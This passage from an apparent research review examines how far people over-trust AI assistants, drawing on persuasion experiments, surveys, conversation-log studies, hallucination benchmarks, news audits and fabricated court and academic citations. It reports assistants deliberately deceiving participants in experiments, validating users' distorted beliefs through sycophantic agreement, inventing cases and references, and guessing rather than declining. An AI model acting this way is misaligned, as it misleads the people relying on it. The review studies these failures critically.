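The researchers scored the summaries and travel plans by the share of planted errors left in them. For the rankings, they compared how far each person's ranking was from an expert ranking, with and without the assistant. They then compared these scores with logs of what each person did on screen.

People who kept more of the errors in their travel plans copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking whole paragraphs without editing them. Those who kept fewer errors pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text. Careful users also tended to read the task before turning to the assistant. In the ranking task, some people who relied heavily on the assistant checked its list again for almost every item, while others read it once and then ranked the items themselves. A few paused over an answer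 and questioned the assistant about it, but adopted it anyway.

Some of these links are close to automatic. Anyone who pastes a whole paragraph pastes its errors too, and someone who writes a very short summary leaves most of them out without spotting any. Some patterns also rest on few people, including one group of seven. The researchers set the time limit so that participants would need the assistant, told them to use it, and warned that they might earn less if they didn't take the experiment seriously, so heavy copying may show haste rather than trust. The study is better evidence that planted errors can get into finished work, and of what careless use looks like, than of how often this happens outside the laboratory.

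### Passing it on

Very few experiments measure whether people spread what an assistant has told them. The best evidence comes from the fourth study by Costello and colleagues, in which 1,272 people wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to one of four models. They also said how likely they would be to share each post.

When the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would probably post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22. When Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theory, the share who would probably post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was clearly more than chance. Conversations with these three models had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points.

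Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This is plausible, but for ethical reasons the participants didn't post anything. They also started out unsure of their theories, and people who had believed them for years might be less cautious. The result may not apply to more private sharing either. Someone who pastes a wrong admission price into a travel plan and sends it to three friends has spread the error without deciding to say anything in public.

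DeVerna and colleagues asked one group whether they believed headlines and another whether they would share them, and the results sometimes differed. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled true headlines as false, belief in them fell, but willingness to share them did not clearly fall. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on false headlines, willingness to share them rose by about 10 points, though that result is based on only two headlines.

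To spread, a claim also has to convince the next person. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that in one of the experiments on AI summaries and web links, 1,501 people read advice that others had written after using one of the two sources. The readers didn't know which source the writers had used, but they found the advice based on AI less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to adopt it. This might slow the spread of an assistant's mistakes, but it would also slow the spread of its good advice.

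An assistant can also move people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models tried to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions. Signing a petition is public, but it doesn't necessarily pass a factual claim to anybody. None of these experiments followed a false claim from an assistant, through a user, to a second person who came to believe it.

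### Whether corrections undo the effect

Corrections can work well when they come immediately. After the misleading conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI had deceived them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. One participant was 49% sure that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour before talking to GPT-4o, 99% sure afterwards, and 10% sure after the correction. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to 5.8 points below its level before the misleading conversation.

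Costello and colleagues say the corrections more than undid the effect, but comparing people's final belief with their initial belief is a generous standard. People who heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below where they started, so those who were first misled and then corrected still believed it about 6 points more than they did. In the second study, the gap was nearly 10 points. Part of it may exist because the corrections aimed to rebut particular claims rather than argue against the whole theory.

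Other corrections have been weaker. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues had people read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the view that tax cuts for the rich benefit everybody. In the first experiment, neither ChatGPT's usual disclaimer nor an advance explanation of why AI can be wrong detectably reduced the article's influence, though the explanation did lower people's trust in AI.

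In the second experiment, with 620 people, a short correction afterwards reduced the article's influence but didn't remove it. When people received both the advance explanation and the correction, their views weren't detectably different from those of a group that hadn't read the misleading claims. The correction was 77 words long and didn't answer each argument, which may be why it was less effective than a conversation. It also wasn't detectably better than the advance explanation alone, so the experiment is weak evidence that correcting people afterwards works better than warning them first. Participants were just as influenced when the article carried a human author's name, which suggests that excessive faith in AI wasn't the main problem.

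Warnings may be more effective before a conversation than before an article. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning gave people some protection from a model meant to change their views. But in *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the AI was meant to change their minds were persuaded about as much as those who didn't. If a warning does make people harder to persuade, they may also become less willing to accept corrections.

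All these corrections came from researchers who knew exactly which claims were false, and they reached people within the same session. Outside an experiment, a correction would also have to reach everyone the user had passed the claim on to.

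## Surveys and records of everyday use

In experiments, volunteers answer questions chosen by a researcher, often with an assistant that has been told to give wrong answers. In everyday life, people decide for themselves what to ask, whether to look an answer up and whether to use an assistant at all. Surveys and saved conversations offer some evidence about those decisions, but the two seem to conflict. Many people tell pollsters that they are wary of AI answers, yet most saved conversations show no sign that the user checked anything. This is partly because the two sources cover different people and measure different things.

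### What people say about trust

The largest recent survey covered 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories, about 2,000 in each, in early 2026. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, reports in *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) that 20% trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 22% for news on social media and 37% for news in general.

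More than three-quarters of the 20% who trust chatbots for news don't use them for it. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of users trusted chatbots for news, compared with 17% of non-users. Only about 10% of people used chatbots for news in a given week, so about 44 users and 153 non-users in a typical thousand people would trust them.

Trust and use also go together across countries. The UK had the lowest figures for both, with 6% of people trusting chatbots for news and 4% using them. A single survey can't show whether people use chatbots because they trust them, or trust them because they have used them and liked the answers.

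American surveys also suggest lukewarm trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Among those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot, and 46% had little trust or none. In the same group, 72% found the summaries at least somewhat useful, so at least 19% found them useful without trusting them much. A summary they doubt can still help people find a page worth reading.

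Newer surveys cover use more than trust. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots and 60% read AI summaries in search results. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" and 51% said yes. This wording groups people who ask one question a month with daily users, who made up 24% of adults in February.

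Gottfried and colleagues also asked users whether chatbots helped or hurt how informed they were. About 57% said chatbots helped and about 10% said they hurt. (The published figures, 28% and 5%, are shares of all adults, half of whom don't use chatbots.) The 10% doesn't measure how many users a chatbot has misled, because someone who picked up a false belief from a chatbot and never found out will probably say it helped.

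The same problem affects questions about health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, used the June survey to ask about eight health reasons for using a chatbot, such as working out what is causing symptoms or making sense of lab results. A third of adults (34%) had used one for at least one of these reasons. Of these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% unhelpful. But a patient can find an explanation helpful because it is clear, quick and free, whether or not it is right. Kikuchi and colleagues cite earlier Pew research in which people who used chatbots for health information were more likely to call them convenient than accurate.

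The most distrustful people often don't use chatbots at all. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues found that 76% of non-users, or nearly four in ten American adults, gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason, and 45% of non-users called it a major one. Lack of interest (83%) and worries about personal information (79%) were even more common reasons, so better accuracy might not persuade many non-users to start. Because non-users leave no conversations to study, records of chatbot use describe a more trusting group than the general public.

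Like trust questionnaires, these surveys can't show whether anyone trusts AI too much. The 46% who have little or no trust in AI summaries may include many people who under-trust them.

### Age, education and country

Young adults use chatbots much more than older adults but are more pessimistic about AI. In February, 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. But 48% of the under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. General pessimism about AI is a poor guide to how much people believe its outputs, because a young person who fears for her job may still think that a chatbot gives good answers about tax.

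Older people who use chatbots seem at least as willing as younger ones to ask them about health. Among those aged 65 and over, 17% used chatbots for health in June and 23% used them at all in February, a ratio of about three-quarters. Among those under 30, the figures were 44% and 66%, a ratio of two-thirds. The comparison is rough because the June and February figures come from different surveys.

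Use and trust also vary with education and income. Among college graduates, 44% used chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with no more than a high-school education. Upper-income Americans were more likely than lower-income ones to have at least some trust in AI summaries (63% against 50%), while Republicans and Democrats hardly differed. These figures give no reason to assume that over-trust is mainly a problem of less educated people, although better-educated users may also have better ways to check the outputs.

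### What people say about checking

In 27 of its markets, the Reuters Institute asked people who used chatbots for news how often they clicked through to the original source, and 42% said they always or often did. The figure was 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. Among people who used search engines for news, 44% said they always or often clicked through, as did 36% of those who used social media.

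The same question also produced a much lower figure of 4%, which is the share of all respondents who always or often clicked through from a chatbot. The two figures agree, because 91% of respondents didn't use chatbots for news, and 42% of the remaining 9% is about 4%. The 4% is not evidence that chatbot users hardly ever check, because most of the respondents it leaves out didn't use chatbots for news.

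People also click through for reasons other than checking. Of chatbot users who clicked through, 51% said they wanted more detail about the story. They were slightly more likely than people coming from search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. A third of chatbot users said they asked the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source was. This could be a sensible first step, but it still relies on the chatbot's judgement.

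Another survey, described in the National Law Review press release *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI*, asked directly about verification. It found that 17.4% of AI users always verify AI-generated information, compared with 14% of daily users, and that about 12% rarely or never do. The full headline includes the claim that only 17% consistently check the answers, but about 70% fall somewhere between always and rarely checking. Always checking would also be strange, since it would remove most of the point of asking. The press release deserves less weight than the Pew and Reuters Institute surveys, which explain how they chose their questions and samples.

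It also includes a surprising difference by age, with 33% of adults aged 61 and over trusting AI search more than Google, compared with 23% of those aged 18 to 28. If that is right, a sizeable minority of the age group that uses chatbots least has a high opinion of AI answers.

### How researchers classify a conversation

*Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of saved conversations to look for signs that an assistant has distorted someone's beliefs. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from about a week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations and worked from summaries.

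A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. The scale closest to over-trust is "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation will leave the user with a false picture of the world. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information as severe.

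These ratings mostly describe what the assistant did, and a user could dismiss even an answer rated severe. For conversations rated moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that the user had accepted the distortion. Examples include a user telling the assistant that it had opened her eyes, or ending a relationship because of what it had confirmed.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 a day that showed these signs.

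The paper describes its estimates of actual harm as a likely lower bound, because people can be misled without showing it in the conversation. That is true, but classifier errors could also inflate the estimates. Signs of a distorted belief are so rare that if the classifier wrongly flagged them in one of every 4,000 conversations, false alarms would make up about half of the total.

The published accuracy check doesn't rule this out. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's rating, but there were only four levels, so a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The results also contained clear errors. One scale was meant to identify users who treated the assistant as an authority over them, but the second most common pattern in the flagged conversations was the reverse, with users making the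 assistant call them "Master".

Even a perfect classifier would not quite measure over-trust, because one conversation rarely shows what evidence the user had about the assistant's reliability. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that deferring to an authority can be appropriate.

The study is more useful for showing which topics carry more risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, as did about 5% of those about health. For software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations, the rate was below 1%. In conversations that risked distorting beliefs, the assistant most often did so by agreeing with something the user already thought, and only rarely by inventing facts. The most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. A user who suspects that her colleagues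 are plotting against her, and hears from Claude that she is right, already held that belief, so if she trusts Claude too much, she does so by treating its agreement as independent evidence.

People seldom noticed, and most users who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief went on expressing it. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion and for those in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was below average when users regretted acting on the assistant's advice, for example after sending a former partner a message it had drafted. This is another reason to give little weight to surveys in which people call chatbots helpful.

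The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise could mean that people had come to trust Claude with more personal matters, or that different people were leaving ratings. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them.

### How often users question a reply

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring everyday checking. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January 2026. The study used a language model to classify whether the user showed each of eleven behaviours at any point in the conversation. Three of these behaviours involve judging what Claude had written. The table compares conversations in which Claude did and didn't produce something like a document, a piece of code or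 an app.

| What the user did at least once | All conversations | Claude made a document, code or app | It didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked a fact or claim that mattered | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| Questioned reasoning that didn't hold up | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Pointed out that Claude might lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |

The 8.7% is a share of all conversations, including those with nothing to check, such as a request to make an email more polite. It can therefore understate how often users check when there is a claim worth checking. If only three in ten conversations contained such a claim, and all the checking took place in those, users would have checked in 29% of them. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many conversations called for a check, or how many of Claude's answers were wrong.

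The log also leaves out checking that users did silently or somewhere else. Asking Claude whether it is sure about a train may count as checking, but a traveller who looks at the railway's timetable in another tab without mentioning it has made a better check that the log doesn't show. Records of conversations therefore tend to miss the most useful kind of checking.

This makes the lower figures for documents, code and apps hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that a polished product may look finished and so discourage questions, but also that people may be checking it outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. A programmer whose app crashes can tell something is wrong without asking Claude to justify its reasoning.

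In a study of Claude users, those who refined Claude's work were far more likely to question its reasoning than those who didn't (17.9% versus 3.2%). Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation partly for this reason. However, a longer conversation gives users more answers to question, and questioning an answer makes the conversation longer, so some of the association is automatic. The users in the study were also probably early adopters who were comfortable with AI.

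In health, much of the checking probably happens offline. PBS reports a February 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which about eight in ten US adults had gone to a doctor or other professional for health information in the past year, and about three in ten had used AI tools. Many people who asked a chatbot must therefore also have seen a professional, though not necessarily about the same problem. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 22% of adults used chatbots to learn more about a diagnosis they had already received from a doctor.

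### Whether people open the sources

Records of clicks are better evidence than people's memories of what they clicked. The Reuters Institute cites figures from the web analytics company Chartbeat showing that visits from ordinary Google search results to more than 2,500 sites fell by 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States. In the institute's own survey, the share of people who mainly reach news through search had fallen by only 3 percentage points among those under 35 and was unchanged among older people.

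Both could be true if people still start with a search but open fewer of the results. Google was adding AI summaries to more searches during this period, and a reader satisfied with the summary has no need to go further. But Chartbeat's totals don't show which searches produced a summary, so they can't show how much of the fall the summaries caused. Google also leaves summaries off most searches for breaking news. Testing the explanation would require browsing records that match each summary people saw with the links they opened under it.

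An unopened link under an AI summary doesn't show over-trust, since looking further may not be worth the time. Browsing records would be more informative if researchers also knew which summaries were wrong and could see whether people opened more links under those.

### Explaining the gap

The survey answers and the usage logs conflict less than they seem to, because surveys measure the share of people who check and logs measure the share of conversations that include a check. If every user checked facts in about 9% of conversations, all of them could truthfully say that they sometimes verify AI output, yet about 91% of conversations would contain no check. The Reuters Institute's respondents were also talking about news, while Anthropic's figures cover uses as varied as recipes and spreadsheets.

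Some people probably exaggerate how careful they are. In the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, who co-wrote the survey report, warns that people may misremember how often they click through or give the answer that sounds responsible. The 42% is therefore an unreliable measure of how often people click. The comparison with search engines (44%) may be more reliable, if people exaggerate by similar amounts about both. A wish to please an interviewer can't explain everything, since Pew's participants could answer online, without an interviewer.

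Low stakes are probably the main reason so few conversations contain a check. People often ask an assistant to rewrite text, brainstorm or write code that they will test anyway. But low stakes can't explain the lack of checks in the conversations about relationships and persecution in *Who's in Charge?*, where some users ended relationships or lost money. Checking is difficult in those cases because users can't look up what a former boyfriend is thinking, and they sometimes suspect the friends who might know.

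Habit and deserved trust are harder to separate, because both would produce the same log. If daily users really are less likely than others to verify every answer, they may have become lazy or learned from experience which answers they can rely on. Researchers could test this by seeing whether the same person checks more when a mistake would be serious or when the assistant is doing something it often gets wrong. Someone whose trust was based on experience would check more in those cases, while someone acting from habit would check about equally often. The lower rates of questioning for documents and code could be a sign of habit, since Anthropic notes that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks, but only if those users weren't testing the results elsewhere.

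People who use an assistant to decide whether to consult an expert may have the most to lose from over-trust. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 15% of US adults used chatbots to help decide whether to go to a doctor. PBS describes an assistant principal called Wilson, who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot to judge whether an ailment is worth taking time off for an appointment. This is sensible if the assistants are good at recognising which ailments are minor. But if one of them wrongly tells her not to worry, she will skip the appointment at which a doctor might have found the mistake.

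## False claims from assistants in news, courts and research

Whether people trust an assistant too much depends on how often it is wrong, which surveys and saved conversations don't record. Tests of assistants measure this, but the same model can have an error rate of 2% on one test and 50% on another. In documented cases from courts, governments and science, people whose job was to check the false output also failed to catch it.

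### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks AI models factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer to the remaining questions, not how often its answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 6 out of 100 questions wrongly. If one gets 90 right, its hallucination rate is 60%, or 6 of the remaining 10. If the other gets 40 right, its rate is 10%, or 6 of the remaining 60.

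Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives late-October rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Google was then offering the two Gemini models only to selected users.

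For three of these models, the published scores also make it possible to work out roughly how many answers were wrong.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered fully right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

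A user who is 95% sure of every full answer would have about the right confidence with Argon, slightly too much with Carbon and 16 percentage points too much with Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than the other two, and Argon doesn't fully answer about half of them. Someone who can easily check an answer might reasonably prefer Opus 5.5, even though it guesses.

These figures don't measure how often an assistant makes errors in everyday use. The questions are hard, partly because Artificial Analysis dropped those that most models had learned to answer, and they test what a model can recall, whereas many assistants can search the web. OpenAI's hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra was far lower. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the company changed it from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Both 2% and 50% could be accurate because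 the tests differ, but users who see only one figure will have very different ideas of how far to trust the model, depending on which one they see.

The rates also change quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 81% for GPT-5.1 in November 2025. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. The questions changed in October, so small differences across that date mean little, but a fall from 88% to 11% is too large to dismiss. Progress isn't steady, since GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than the model it replaced.

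### Answers about the news

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The share is 81% when smaller faults are included, according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*.

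The 45% includes many answers with sourcing problems, so it is not the share of answers that were false. In 31% of answers the attribution was missing, misleading or wrong, while 20% had major accuracy problems. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Francis as the current Pope several months after his death. It also reports that 72% of Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. If all four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 17%, so Gemini accounts for much of the 45%.

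Bad sourcing can harm readers even when the answer is true. If an assistant attributes a claim to a broadcaster that never made it, readers who trust that broadcaster will be too confident in the claim, and they will find it harder to check because they will look in the wrong place. The BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the audit also lists as faults an over-confident tone and answers that change with the wording of a question.

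Even the 20% rate of major inaccuracies is serious for news, and a reader who felt 95% sure that any one of these answers had none would have been over-trusting. But the answers date from mid-2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones that produced them. The graders also worked for broadcasters, which have a stake in how assistants use their journalism, and they didn't grade human-written summaries of the same stories for comparison.

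A more recent British audit, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, is more favourable. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and closely examined the answers to 22 of the questions, on topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive topics. The most common failings were subtler. Chatbots gave outdated figures as current or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

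An answer that presents England's rules as the rules for the whole UK will be right for about five in six people there and wrong for someone in Scotland, who will see nothing in it to suggest that it doesn't apply to her. Full Fact also found a few cases in which a chatbot's answer to the same question changed materially, so a single test is weak evidence of what a chatbot will tell the next person who asks.

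### Questions about known falsehoods

NewsGuard regularly audits chatbots by asking them about false claims already circulating online. In August 2025, ten leading chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their responses, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of responses that corrected the claim rose from 51% to 65%.

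The chatbots had stopped declining to answer, as models do when their developers reward guessing, and they got about half of the extra questions wrong. The rise therefore doesn't show that they had become less knowledgeable. For someone who believed everything a chatbot wrote, the change was still harmful, because a refusal would at least have left her uncertain. NewsGuard's rate is also much higher than an ordinary user would encounter, because every prompt concerns a falsehood and a third imitate someone trying to get the chatbot to write propaganda.

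Newer models still have trouble with questions about false claims. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots in August about fake content and false claims, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. Mistakes are understandable before a fact-check appears, because there may be little reliable text to find, but they are harder to excuse afterwards. A user who assumes that an assistant would have found any published correction trusts it too much.

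The result seems to conflict with the charity's ten-week audit, in which no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods. The most likely explanation is that the claims differ in age. Voter ID rules have official pages and years of coverage, which a fake image only hours old may lack.

### Invented cases in court

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-documented case of a false output getting past professionals. Early in 2023, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to find precedents for a client who said a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Schwartz later told the court he had believed ChatGPT couldn't make cases up, which is rare direct evidence of over-trust. When he looked for one of the cases ChatGPT had given him and couldn't find it, he supposed it might be unpublished.

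Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca mistakenly trusted Schwartz and didn't look up the cases. Once a person adopts an assistant's false claim, others may believe it because they trust that person, without thinking about AI at all.

Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cases and told the court. The judge, Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to file copies, and the two lawyers filed fake opinions that ChatGPT had generated. In June 2023 Castel fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and that the matter would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up when Avianca first questioned the cases.

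Courts are better than most institutions at catching invented citations because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look for mistakes, but they still miss some. In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist, and the trial judge signed it. The wife appealed, and the state's Court of Appeals threw the order out in June 2025. The appeals court suspected that AI had produced the citations but couldn't be sure.

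False output has also come from judges' own offices. Two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. They later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT in preparing one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. Both orders had gone out before the usual review, which might have caught the errors, so poor supervision was as much to blame as excessive faith in a chatbot.

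Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. If the count is roughly right, the tracker was adding nearly four cases a day. In one case, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. The count should be treated with some caution because Voss doesn't name the tracker, and the article's 4.2% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon disagrees with the 11% that Artificial Analysis published.

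The eightfold rise occurred partly because more lawyers were using AI and because judges and opponents had learned to look for invented cases, so it doesn't mean that lawyers had become eight times as careless. The best-known database of such rulings, which the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains, includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal did more than mention the problem in passing. It omits fake citations that lawyers catch before filing and those that nobody notices.

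Calculating a rate would require knowing how many filings people prepared with AI, and no court records that number. American courts receive tens of millions of new cases a year, so 1,598 could be a tiny fraction of the AI-assisted filings or a small part of a much larger undetected problem. It is also unclear how these people would have done without AI. Lawyers miscited cases long before chatbots, though they seldom invented whole ones. Many of those caught are representing themselves. Without AI, they might have cited nothing or missed a good argument that an assistant could have found.

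### Government reports and scientific papers

Readers of a consultant's report usually have less reason to look for mistakes than an opposing lawyer does. In July 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte review of its system for penalising welfare recipients. It had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a colleague whose work he knew with a book he had never heard of. The book didn't exist, and the review also included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

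The people who wrote the report, Deloitte's reviewers and the department that accepted it all missed the false references. Each could assume that somebody else had looked them up. Rudge noticed the problem because he knew the field well enough to find the title odd, which few readers would. Deloitte agreed to repay part of the fee and issued a corrected version in October, which disclosed that its authors had used an OpenAI language model. Deloitte didn't directly blame the model for the errors, but invented books by real scholars are a familiar kind of hallucination.

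The department said the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. Both may well have been sound, but officials who believed them because of the cited scholarship had less evidence than they thought.

In May 2025 the White House published a report on children's health that cited several studies that don't exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she hadn't written it. A spokeswoman blamed formatting problems, and the White House replaced the report. The citations looked like a language model's work, but the government never confirmed that it had used one, so the case is stronger evidence of poor checking than of over-trust in AI.

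Invented references also get past the experts who review scientific papers before publication. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, scanned more than 4,800 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In January 2026 it reported about a hundred invented citations in some fifty papers. Several reviewers had read each paper, but reviewers mostly judge the methods and results, and few have time to look up every reference.

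GPTZero scanned a whole set of papers, so its count can be turned into a rate, unlike the count of court cases. About 1% of the papers had at least one invented citation. If a typical paper has 40 references, about one reference in 2,000 was invented. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such problems, and its software could have missed some. The conference's organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings.

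Researchers also cited papers inaccurately before AI. In a 2015 review of studies of medical journals, Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge found that about a quarter of the statements attributed to other papers misrepresented them, and about 12% did so seriously. An invented reference is easy to catch because anyone who searches for the paper will fail to find it. But if an assistant cites a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, only someone who reads the paper will notice. Counts of nonexistent references therefore miss what may be the more common error, and they can't show whether AI has made that error more or less frequent.

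Researchers whose papers cite nonexistent sources may not have over-trusted an assistant. Someone who asks one to tidy up a bibliography may rely on the result without having any opinion about whether it is accurate. The harm falls mainly on readers, who reasonably assume that a published paper's references exist.

### Asking a chatbot during breaking news

On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies publicly, so everyone reading the thread sees the answer. People ask most urgently during breaking news, when a model has the least reliable material to draw on.

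In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles, the *San Francisco Chronicle* published photographs of National Guard soldiers sleeping on floors, and California's governor shared them. When users asked Grok where the photographs came from, it replied that they were probably from Afghanistan in 2021, although the newspaper had already checked them. People who believed Grok doubted authentic evidence, which can be as damaging as accepting a fake.

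The same month, during the war between Israel and Iran, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts related to Grok's role as a fact-checker. One widely shared AI-generated video appeared to show a bombed airport. Grok's replies alternated between treating the damage as real and denying it, sometimes within minutes, and they placed the airport in different cities. A user who read only one confident reply would have missed these contradictions, which were good evidence that Grok's answers about the video were unreliable.

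These records show how an error can reach a large audience, but not how many people believed it. Some users tag Grok as a joke or to embarrass whoever wrote the post, and others ignore the answer if they dislike it. The records also don't show whether readers would have been better informed without Grok. Strangers arguing about a video are a poor source too, and in experiments, conversations with AI have corrected many false beliefs. Comparing Grok with the alternatives would require a sample of all its fact-checks, including the correct ones that don't make the news.

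In August 2025 the news agency AFP published a photograph by its own photographer of a severely malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza. When users asked about the photograph, Grok misidentified it as a picture of a girl in Yemen in 2018. People believed Grok and accused Aymeric Caron, a French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation.

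## Cases in which a machine was believed over a person

Caron had described the photograph correctly, and AFP could confirm it. Many people who contradict a machine have no one to confirm their account, and some have gone to prison because a court or a police officer believed the machine.

The machines in the best-documented cases included an accounting program, face-matching software and formulas that turn a person's records into a risk score. Most were not AI assistants, but the people affected were in the same position as the warehouse worker whose manager believes an assistant over her, because each gave a true account that conflicted with a machine's output. The cases differ in how much credibility the machine deserved, whether prejudice made things worse, and how far the person could contest the output.

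### The Post Office and Horizon

In the late 1990s the British Post Office began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches, had to cover any losses, and Horizon often showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office demanded the money and prosecuted many subpostmasters who couldn't explain where it had gone. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

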